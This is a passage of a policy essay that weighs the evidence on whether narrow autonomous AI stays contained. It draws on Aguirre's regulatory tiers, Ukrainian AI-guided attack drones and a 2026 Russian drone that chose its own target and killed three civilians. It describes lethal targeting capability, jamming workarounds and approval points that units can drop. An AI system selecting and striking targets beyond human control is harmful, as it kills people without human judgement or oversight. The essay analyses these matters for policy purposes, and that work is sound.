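# Autonomous drones, targeting software and AI-driven cyber operations since 2022 as evidence on whether narrow autonomy stays contained

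## The claim about narrow systems, and what would count for or against it

A narrow system is an AI system built for a fixed and limited set of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in a video feed. General-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, perform many kinds of task that nobody specifically trained them for. A narrow system can still have a good deal of autonomy, which here means the ability to carry out tasks with many steps or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, unlike a program that labels photographs.

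The distinction matters for law because some proposals for regulating AI would put the heaviest rules on systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and lighter rules on narrow systems. Part of the case for lighter rules is the belief that narrow systems, even autonomous ones, have so far stayed within bounds. For a long time, most of the evidence on this came from cars and trading programs. Much more has become available since 2022. Armies in the war in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack, the Israeli army has used software that proposes people and buildings to strike in Gaza, and in 2025 and 2026 AI models carried out large parts of real cyberattacks.

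### Aguirre's three properties and five tiers

The most explicit scheme of this kind is in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, but he offers the scheme as a personal view, not the institute's official position. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to steer companies towards systems that lack at least one of the three. The exact definitions are in the appendixes.

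A system is strong in autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Aguirre's examples are autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not qualify.

A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, can perform tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, as does MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, lacks it, as do autonomous vehicles and image generators.

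A model has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 meet this definition, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

Aguirre measures intelligence on a system's best tasks, so a narrow system needs only one skill to qualify. Software that picks out armoured vehicles as well as a trained observer would count as intelligent, even if it were useless at everything else. Aguirre's wording also covers what a system "can easily be made" to do. That includes models that only answer questions when the developer releases them, but become agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps) once somebody connects the tools.

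Aguirre builds five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, from the three properties. A system's tier depends on how many of the properties are strong, except at the top, where it depends on the amount of computation. In the table below, FLOP are single arithmetic operations, and a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk stays below an accepted level.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
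|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case with national approval, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two of them | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent safety audits, with approval wherever people can use the model |
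| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap |

A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published its own version, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which counts in the same way but makes somewhat different demands. Every RT-1 system needs a safety audit by national authorities, and the developer of an RT-2 system must quantify the risk of major harm. The institute compares this to the rules for American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is less than one in a million.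 It uses tiers to avoid burdening "relatively low-risk/narrow systems". By joining the two terms with a slash, the institute treats low risk and narrowness as nearly the same thing, but it does not argue that they are.

### The safe harbor for narrow systems

Besides tiers of requirements that a developer must meet before a system goes into use, Aguirre proposes liability rules for the damage it does afterwards. AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would carry strict, joint and several liability. The developer would pay even if no one could prove fault, and all the companies responsible for the product would answer for the harm and settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

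He pairs this regime with several safe harbors, which are legal categories whose members escape the strictest rules or liability. AI can qualify by being "weak" (roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks), "narrow" ("having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations") or "passive" (very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement), and any one of these qualities is enough. Two other harbors cover models below a threshold of computation and AI with a guarantee of safety and controllability. A system in a harbor faces ordinary liability, which in the United States requires the injured party to show fault.

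To qualify for the safe harbor, the developer of a narrow system must prepare a safety case, and an agency, or an auditor it has credentialed, must approve it. In Aguirre's summary of the scheme, developers qualify by demonstrating that a system is weak, narrow or passive, while demonstrating that it is safe is a separate route. A developer on the narrow route therefore has to prove only that the system's scope is limited, and the law presumes that a system with limited scope poses manageable danger.

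Under Aguirre's scheme, a narrow system such as a self-driving car could face heavy regulation without enhanced liability. The car is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. If it also drives as well as an expert human driver, it is strong in intelligence on Aguirre's definition, and two strong properties put it in RT-2, the tier with the second-heaviest requirements that the three properties can trigger. Its maker would have to register it, write a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and submit to independent audits. Yet Aguirre names the self-driving car as a product that would keep its present regulation "but not enhanced liability", so the victim of an accident would still have to prove somebody's fault.

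That is a real concession, because Aguirre argues for strict liability by pointing out that fault is hard to trace in AI systems, which are complex, poorly understood and involve many parties. Much of this also holds for the neural networks in a car. He also expects the safe harbors to become "relatively lighter regulatory regimes" as regulation arrives, which would extend the concession from courts to regulators.

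The claim allows that narrow autonomous systems can be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre puts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic kinds of AI because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems with two of these three properties carry "higher risk and will require major efforts to manage". He compares a tool-like AI to a chainsaw, which can injure people, and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger. He adds in a footnote that an expert system for virology should probably go in a higher risk tier "even if narrow and passive". He also says that any AI used in weapons must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither.

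The wars can test the presumption behind the liability safe harbor, in conditions much harsher than a public road. Nobody would seek a safe harbor for an attack drone in wartime, though, and Aguirre himself complains that the European Union's AI Act exempts military AI.

### The claim, and who makes it

As an empirical claim, the presumption is that narrow autonomous systems have so far stayed contained. None of the writers who favour the lighter treatment states it that way, so it has to be inferred from their proposals. They mostly describe what narrow systems are like and say little about what such systems have done.

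Aguirre's argument is about predictability. He separates a system's scope (the domains it works in), its behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and its results (its actual outputs). A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. He argues that only the results are unpredictable for narrow AI, while all three can be unpredictable for general-purpose AI. He also calls this another way of defining narrow AI, which weakens the argument as evidence, because if a system counts as narrow only when its scope is predictable, no narrow system could ever surprise anyone with its scope.

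Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and would build superhuman but narrow systems instead because, he argues, narrow systems can be tested for predictable failures. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he gave the example of a tool that schedules flights, whose makers can check that no flight departs after the date the traveller has to arrive. "There are specific predictable edge cases you can check for," he said, whereas nobody can list such cases for a machine that does new physics. He made the same point in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*. The argument is good for flight schedules but weaker where an opponent is trying to create situations the testers never thought of, as crews do when they jam drones' radio and satellite signals or spoof them with false ones.

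Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, used a slightly different criterion. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he said a developer should be able to state before deployment what a system can and cannot do. This is fairly easy for AlphaFold or a network trained only on cancer scans. The host, Gus Docker, suggested that with narrow systems "you get some form of safety built in", which is the closest anyone in this literature comes to stating the claim in everyday words. Miotti answered that general systems could in principle have bounds too, but developers had not yet provided them. He therefore treats narrowness as one way to get the bounds he cares about.

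Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are more guarded in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they write that narrow AI agents "might be operated safely" if limits on their capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They would also restrict such an agent to actions in its own field, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment for drug discovery. They think some of the risk would remain even then, and that narrow AIs could collude with one another.

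*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, comes closest to arguing from the record. It cites AlphaFold as an existing system that brings large benefits and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. That is true, but most of this side's evidence, including AlphaFold, comes from passive systems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and stops, and the cancer scanner returns a finding for a doctor to read. Their good behaviour is weak evidence about narrow systems that act on their own. The post lists self-driving cars among the "high-risk" domains, where the abilities that make a machine useful are hard to separate from those that make it dangerous. In weapons these abilities are the same, because buyers want the ability to destroy.

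On the opposite side, Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster. Its leading example is biological weapons, followed by large cyberattacks. The article grants that some risks, including loss of control, depend on general intelligence, so it agrees with Aguirre on more than its title suggests. Aguirre, in turn, concedes its main point in his footnote on virology.

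A bad record for narrow systems would not defeat the case for the proposals. Aguirre's main argument is that AI combining all three properties is the most dangerous kind, and this could be true even if narrow systems did a great deal of damage. The record is evidence about how much more lightly narrow systems can safely be treated.

### What "contained" means

"Stayed within bounds" is too vague to test, because a system can keep within one kind of bound while breaking another. Containment here has four parts:

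- Task: the system does only the job that people gave it. A washing machine washes clothes and does not start on the dishes.
- Control: people can stop it. An escalator has a red button at each end.
- Harm: the damage stays bounded. A faulty toaster ruins breakfast, and a fuse cuts the current before it ruins the house.
- Spread: the capability stays with its first users. A hospital pharmacy keeps its morphine in a locked cupboard, and few people hold a key.

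The first three are close to the scheme in *Bounded AI might be viable*. *Bounded AI might be viable* asks whether a system's effects are bounded and whether people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the system's field of work. It adds a useful rule: the larger the possible effects, the surer people must be of their ability to interrupt them. Spread comes from the debate on proliferation. Miotti argues that each additional actor with access to a dangerous technology multiplies the chance that something goes wrong. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that even closed models will get out, unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

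The harm limit must be applied carefully in wartime, because weapons are meant to do damage. A drone that destroys the tank its operator chose has worked as intended. The harm limit concerns how much damage is possible, whether intended or not. This includes the damage from one mistake, which might destroy a vehicle or a street, and the total damage, which might have a ceiling or grow with every machine an army adds.

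The arguments from predictable scope, edge cases and AlphaFold's single kind of output all concern only one of these four limits, the task limit. They bear on control only indirectly, in that a machine with one skill has fewer ways to resist a person who wants to switch it off. They establish little about harm, since a system can do only its one job and still do it to thousands of people. They don't address spread, which narrowness might even make worse, because models that are cheaper to run spread more easily, and Aguirre notes that companies are already producing smaller, specialised models that run on cheaper hardware. It would not be surprising, then, if narrow systems did well on the task limit and badly on the others.

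It also matters whether "narrow" describes the model alone or the whole system, including tools, filters and human checks. The post from Convergence Analysis makes this distinction and treats the whole system's abilities as what determines the effects. The weapons are fairly easy to classify, because the software in a drone usually has one function. It is harder to settle whether a general-purpose model given a single job counts as narrow, a question raised by the espionage campaign that hackers ran through Claude in 2025.

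### Two explanations of a good record

Suppose that a narrow autonomous system has been in use for some time and has done little harm beyond what its users wanted. One explanation, the narrowness hypothesis, is that its limited scope kept the harm down, because a system that could do only one thing could not do worse. The other, the other-limits hypothesis, is that something else kept the harm down. Perhaps each strike had an approval point (a step at which the system waits for human consent), the battery lasted only twenty minutes, the army owned only a few of the machines, or the other side shot them down.

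Caution also belongs on that list. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes can do serious harm, in large part because of safety concerns. If they are right, a clean record in such fields may reflect how rarely people have let these systems act alone.

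The difference matters a great deal for policy. If narrowness limits the harm, a legal safe harbor for narrow systems is based on the right property, and those systems will stay manageable as they become cheaper and more numerous. But if other things have limited the harm, such as short battery life, small orders and multiple approval points, armies and companies can remove those limits one at a time while every system stays as narrow as before and keeps its place in the safe harbor.

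The way to tell the hypotheses apart is to ask of each observation how probable it would be if one of them were true, and how probable if the other were. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Write *N* for the narrowness hypothesis, *O* for the other-limits hypothesis and *E* for the observation. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid O)}$$

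In words: the odds on narrowness after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours narrowness and a ratio below 1 favours the other limits. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the observation may be. (The comparison of all the cases, further on, puts numbers into the formula.)

This is why a clean record can be very weak evidence. Suppose an officer carefully reviews every proposal from a targeting program, and nothing terrible happens. Someone who thinks the program is safe because it is narrow would expect that, and so would someone who thinks the officer keeps it safe. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a thousand more such days would hardly change the odds.

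The informative cases are those in which the other limits are gone but the system is still narrow. If an army removes the approval point, buys the machines by the thousand and sends them on long flights, and the damage still stays within a foreseeable size, that supports the narrowness hypothesis, because it would be surprising under the other-limits hypothesis. If the damage grows each time one of those limits is removed, that supports the other-limits hypothesis. General-purpose models provide a comparison. If they stray from their assigned tasks under conditions in which narrow systems keep to theirs, that would be evidence that narrowness helps contain a system, at least for the task limit. Each of the four limits needs its own likelihood ratio, because the same case may favour narrowness on task and count against it on harm.

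*N* and *O* are not strict alternatives, since narrowness may account for part of the containment and a short battery life for the rest, so the odds measure which explains more of it. Multiplying the ratios from several cases is valid only if the cases are independent, and drones that fly in the same war, through the same jamming and with similar batteries, are not. Armies seldom announce that a weapon hit the wrong people, and the victims of a cyberattack often have reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore observe only the absence of a reported breach, which is fairly probable on either hypothesis and so moves the odds less than a verified absence of harm would.

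## Ukrainian attack drones that steer themselves onto a chosen target

Most of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones is used only for terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers also call last-mile navigation. A pilot flies the drone to the right area and marks a target on the video feed. Onboard software then steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight, usually less than a kilometre.

The software is narrow by any definition. *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026), a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues for the French Institute of International Relations, explains that the simplest versions follow a patch of contrast in the picture and need no trained model. Better versions use machine learning to tell one type of object from another, which helps the drone stay locked on the target in cluttered surroundings.

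### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The fullest account of how this works is in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published in March 2025. One of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9. Soldiers fit it to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching the picture from the onboard camera. An attack goes like this:

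1. The crew enters a PIN code. Without it the targeting function stays off, so a captured drone is less useful to the enemy.
2. The pilot flies to the area by radio. The screen shows live video, an enlarged view for identifying targets, and a reading of signal against noise that falls towards zero when somebody is jamming the link.
3. If jamming gets in the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
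4. The pilot finds a target and locks onto it.
5. The onboard computer takes over and flies the drone into the chosen point.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law puts a red square around the target when the pilot flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

The pilot approves the attack by locking the drone onto a target, and until then can call it off by not locking on. After lock-on, while the radio link works, the pilot of a VGI-9 drone can still adjust its path, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank, and CSIS reports that operators can override the autonomous functions. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can call the drone back. Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200–300 m, so a drone that locks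 on from 500 m would have a working link for the first 200 or 300 m and none for the rest.

These drones usually fly only a short time without a link to the operator. Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026), which draws on Russian studies of wreckage and on media reports, estimates that the American-made Hornet, the best known of these weapons, locks on from 300–500 m and dives at up to 200 km/h. At top speed, the dive takes five to nine seconds. Other systems can fly longer without a link. CSIS describes one called ZIR that locks on from a kilometre away and can operate by itself at distances of up to 3 km. At 100 km/h, 3 km takes nearly two minutes, which is long enough for bystanders to arrive near the target.

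### Jamming and the ways around it

An FPV pilot needs one radio signal to see the target and another to steer towards it. Jammers can block both, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukraine's own drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal, which can lag by two or three seconds. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and Ukraine did so because its drones kept losing the signal before reaching their targets.

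Terminal guidance covers only the end of the flight. A drone flying hundreds of kilometres must also navigate, and jamming disrupts satellite navigation too. Kostiuk and colleagues report that at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6%.

Visual navigation works out a drone's position with a camera instead of satellite signals. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route. In flight, the software matches the roads, rivers and contours below to those images. CSIS describes long-range drones that use this method to follow more than 1,000 waypoints, past Russian air defences and a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. But when CSIS published its study, the Lyutyi, the drone behind many of the strikes on Russian oil refineries, still needed an operator for most of its final approach.

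Armies can also counter jamming without giving up human control. In 2024 Russia began to fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in control until impact, though the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that the cable had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations.

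The motive has also widened since then, and an army short of soldiers would want autonomy even if there were no jamming. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation that attacks Russian supply roads, put electronic warfare at about 10% of the effort to stop drones. Nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns make up much of the rest. The officer said that AI also helps with navigation and identifying targets, and allows a crew to launch several drones at once. Autonomy also reduces training time, and CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in between half an hour and a day.

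### Swarms and interceptors

The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that lets a few drones divide up an attack. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission. An operator sets the target, a reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the software on two armed drones determines which drops its bombs first, and when. If one drone runs low on power, the others adjust. The software reduces the crew from nine people to three.

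By September 2025 Ukrainian units had flown more than a hundred swarm missions, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. Swarmer, which makes the software, had tested 25 at once. Early versions exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network. Kostiuk and colleagues found that soldiers at the front were still cautious about swarms in early 2026, partly because of the cost and because the drones were hard to keep in contact. The drones are much less autonomous than the word "swarm" suggests. Swarmer says that people authorise the strikes. The software decides the order and the moment of attack.

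Terminal guidance also works against other drones. Kostiuk and colleagues note that crews choose a chasing, intercepting or diving algorithm depending on whether the target is a vehicle or an aircraft. The Fourth Law has planned sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench, take off by themselves when an enemy drone approached, and ram it or explode beside it. The argument for autonomy is stronger here than against trucks, because two drones meeting head-on approach each other too fast for most pilots and the target has nobody aboard.

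### From 10,000 drones a year to 10,000 in three months

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half of one percent of nearly two million drones in all. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, which reported her estimate, notes that Ukraine had published no target, though others have repeated the estimate as a Ukrainian plan.

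AI guidance onto a chosen target spread quickly among Ukrainian drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. One middle-strike drone is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Rozouvan reported for Janes in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The figure comes from a single unnamed defence source, so it should be treated as approximate. If it is roughly right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in three months as it had ordered AI-guided drones of all types in 2024.

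The basic Hornet flies about 50 km. According to the Azov officer, the corps' own units, rather than the manufacturer, fitted new communications, including Starlink satellite terminals, and changed the propulsion. The corps began using the modified drones in combat in January or February 2026, and they can now reach targets up to 250 km away.

### Who picks the Hornet's target

Descriptions of the Hornet differ on how much it does without its operator. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026), a reporter who spent several days with a crew from the Omega special forces, watched the operator place a cursor on a vehicle and give a "confirm" command, after which the drone tracked and struck it. Shumlianskyi similarly says that the software labels the objects it has detected and the operator chooses among them. But the deputy commander of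 the unit Okunev visited also spoke of detection, guidance and impact in fully automated modes, and Janes describes the drone as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement".

Ukraine's defence ministry describes the software as doing more. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes*, the ministry says that an operator flies a middle-strike drone to a designated map square, where the onboard system takes over, recognises military equipment and automatically puts a tracking marker on it. The ministry does not say there whether a person must confirm the target.

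Russian accounts of the Hornet differ, even when they come from the same person. In July 2026 the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, which might hit a bus full of children. His remarks appeared in Фещук's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti. In October he called the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth and said the drone used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a preset algorithm can also select a target. But Kuzyakin builds drones for Russia, and he had reason to make the Hornet look both reckless and unimpressive.

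The Azov officer's answer reconciles most of this. The Hornet can recognise a target and attack it without anybody's involvement. Usually, though, a person makes the decision, because the corps does not want to rely too much on AI. "Our policy is that the decision should be made exclusively by the operator," the officer said. The approval point on the Hornet is thus a rule that a unit sets for itself, and another unit, or the same one in a worse month, could drop it without changing the drone. That is enough to make the Hornet strongly autonomous on Aguirre's definition, even when an operator confirms every strike. (The next section takes up cases in which drones did choose their own targets.)

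### How often the drones hit

According to widely quoted figures from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and the study's interviewees included manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. A "hit" means an impact within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably strike a tank, but not necessarily in a spot that destroys it.

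The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS describes the drones as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70 or 80%. If the starting rate were 10%, the increase would be seven or eight times. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time by hand, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Most of the benefit therefore goes to average pilots, who are common in an army that is training people quickly.

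Soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press in 2025 were more critical. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called the targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. The makers of the VGI-9, by contrast, advertise strikes on targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles. He found it most useful against targets that were already burning.

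The first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine, in March 2024, was a false start, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics makes guidance systems. He says interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold cheap kits without training and the guidance did not work. Sakharchuk is describing a competitor, but his account is consistent with the complaints.

The Hornet seems to do better against moving vehicles. Okunev writes that it keeps its lock when a driver speeds up or swerves, and his unit claims as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. The claim doesn't include how many drones the crews launched, so it doesn't give a hit rate. The unit's deputy commander attributed part of the increase to better tactics, more experience and closer work with intelligence. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic dive failed to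 allow for small obstacles.

It is easy to see why armies buy the guidance anyway. If each drone hits with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, one hit takes on average 1/*p* drones. At a hit rate of 15%, that is 1/0.15, or 6.7 drones. At 60%, a deliberately more modest figure than CSIS's, it is 1.7. Suppose a drone costs *c* and the guidance module costs *m*. The module lowers the cost of a hit whenever

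$$\frac{c+m}{0.60} < \frac{c}{0.15}, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad m < 3c.$$

The module pays for itself unless it costs more than three times as much as the drone. Estimates of its price run from $50 to $150, so it would be worth fitting to almost any drone. The same formula explains the collapse of 2024, because a module that does not raise the hit rate is a waste of money at any price.

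For the other side, total hits matter most. If 15% of ten thousand drones hit their targets, that makes 1,500 hits, and at 60% it makes 6,000. If Ukraine put guidance on half its drones and made those four times as effective, the same number of drones would score two and a half times as many hits. Breaking Defense expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" from that change, which is too high.

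### Wrong targets and civilian casualties

It is hard to find a confirmed case of terminal guidance steering a Ukrainian drone away from its pilot's chosen target and into civilians or friendly troops. Kuzyakin described what might happen to a bus but named no incident. Shumlianskyi mentions cases where a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and infers that Russian mobile fire teams may be on the drone's list of priority targets. Those cases show that the target can change in flight, but not whether the operator or the software changed it.

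Caution probably explains part of the clean record. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that units generally avoided AI targeting at the front line, where friendly troops are close, and used it mainly against fixed targets 40–120 km away. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern. It also means that for some time units rarely used the software where it was most likely to kill the wrong people.

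Short-range drones of all kinds killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, or about 80 casualties a month, according to UN monitors cited in UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that the monitors recorded 111 dead and 710 injured in July 2026 alone, the highest monthly toll from these weapons since the full-scale invasion began. In October, the drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, which was 19% of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

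It is unknown how many of these people were casualties of AI guidance. The UN's published totals sort casualties by type of weapon and don't distinguish drones on terminal guidance from those that a pilot steered all the way. The rise between 2025 and 2026 coincides with the spread of AI guidance, but this is weak evidence that AI guidance caused it, because the number of drones and the intensity of the war also changed. Up to April 2025, 89% of the civilian casualties from short-range drones were in territory that Ukraine controlled, whereas Ukraine uses the Hornets on the Russian side.

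The UN's count of civilian deaths is weakest in occupied territory. In October 2026 the UN mission could verify only 12 civilian deaths there from weapons of all kinds. Russian authorities alleged at least 90, and the mission had no access to check most of the claims. It is also unclear whether the UN would count a Hornet as a short-range drone or a long-range weapon. If a Hornet hit the wrong truck on the road to Mariupol, the victims might well never appear in the UN's figures.

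Human operators also caused much of the documented harm. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) summarises a UN bulletin on attacks in which drone operators deliberately targeted civilians who were driving, cycling or walking outdoors. Those operators had live video and could have turned away, so requiring human approval limits harm only if the person at the controls wants to limit it.

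### The drones and the four limits

The drones have kept to their task, even when their guidance has failed and they have missed, lost their lock or mistaken a puddle for a truck. This weakly supports the narrowness hypothesis on the task limit, because software that follows a marked object for ten seconds has little opportunity to do anything else. The puddle errors also count against Yampolskiy's argument about predictable edge cases, as do the trucks that Russian troops have painted in zebra stripes to confuse the recognition software. The Omega crew dismissed the stripes, but Ukrainian engineers continually retrain their models to keep up with decoys and camouflage.

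The operator controls the drone until it locks onto a target. After that, control depends on a radio link that the enemy is trying to cut. The Hornet's programmable self-destruct mode adds a safeguard, but a timer or preset condition can't replace a person who can see that something has gone wrong. The loss of control has been tolerable mainly because it lasts a few seconds. How long it lasts depends on the range, and ZIR's 3 km range shows that makers can extend it without making the software any less narrow.

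A single mistake can do only limited harm, because a Hornet's warhead weighs at most 4.5 kg, enough to destroy a truck or a lightly armoured vehicle but not an apartment block. Warhead size does not limit the total harm from many strikes. Between 2024 and 2026 Ukraine bought many more of these drones, and the Azov corps increased the Hornet's range fivefold. Commanders told Okunev that the Hornet had raised the number of successful strikes tenfold in some areas. Ukraine intended nearly all of this damage, and inflicted it on an invading army. But the damage grew with the number of drones and their range while the software stayed as narrow as before, which is much more likely under the other-limits hypothesis than under the narrowness hypothesis.

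Containment was weakest in how far these drones' technology spread. Russia was never really behind Ukraine. It had put a similar feature on its Lancet drone and apparently abandoned it by early 2024, before Ukraine's version worked reliably. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Russian forces fitting automatic guidance to the Lancet again. Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Russia was also using drones that identify military vehicles on highways and dodge interceptors. American soldiers demonstrated the Hornet in Germany in March 2026 and began training on it in May, and US Marines took part in a demonstration in California in July. Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) that in September a Swedish drone with NATO backing found and struck a target within an area that people had drawn on a map.

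The technique's narrowness helped it spread, because a model with one job needs only a cheap chip and a small set of training images. Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, and CSIS thinks the encryption slows the Russians down considerably. Encryption protects what Ukraine has learned from its own battlefield data, but much of the rest is freely available, including the open-source vision models that Ukrainian developers started from. Skydio, an American company with about 1,000 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, developed its first tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes.

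## Drones that chose their own targets in 2026

With terminal guidance, a person marks the target and software steers the drone onto it. In the summer of 2026, two reports described attacks in which nobody marked a target. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials say its software was choosing what to hit. The other attack took place in 2024 but became public only in June 2026, when a Ukrainian drone maker told New Scientist that his quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers with no human involvement after launch. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is considerably better, though the most important part comes from one side in the war.

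### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). The drone was a Molniya, a small aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. It was heading for a gas station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal.

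The crew programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. On the way, it found its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Once it got close, the software looked for a type of object its developers had trained it to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and steered towards it.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones on the city since May 2026. Local air defence officials told Kramer the targets have included gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Russia's reasons for choosing these targets for its tests are unclear.

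### The forensic evidence

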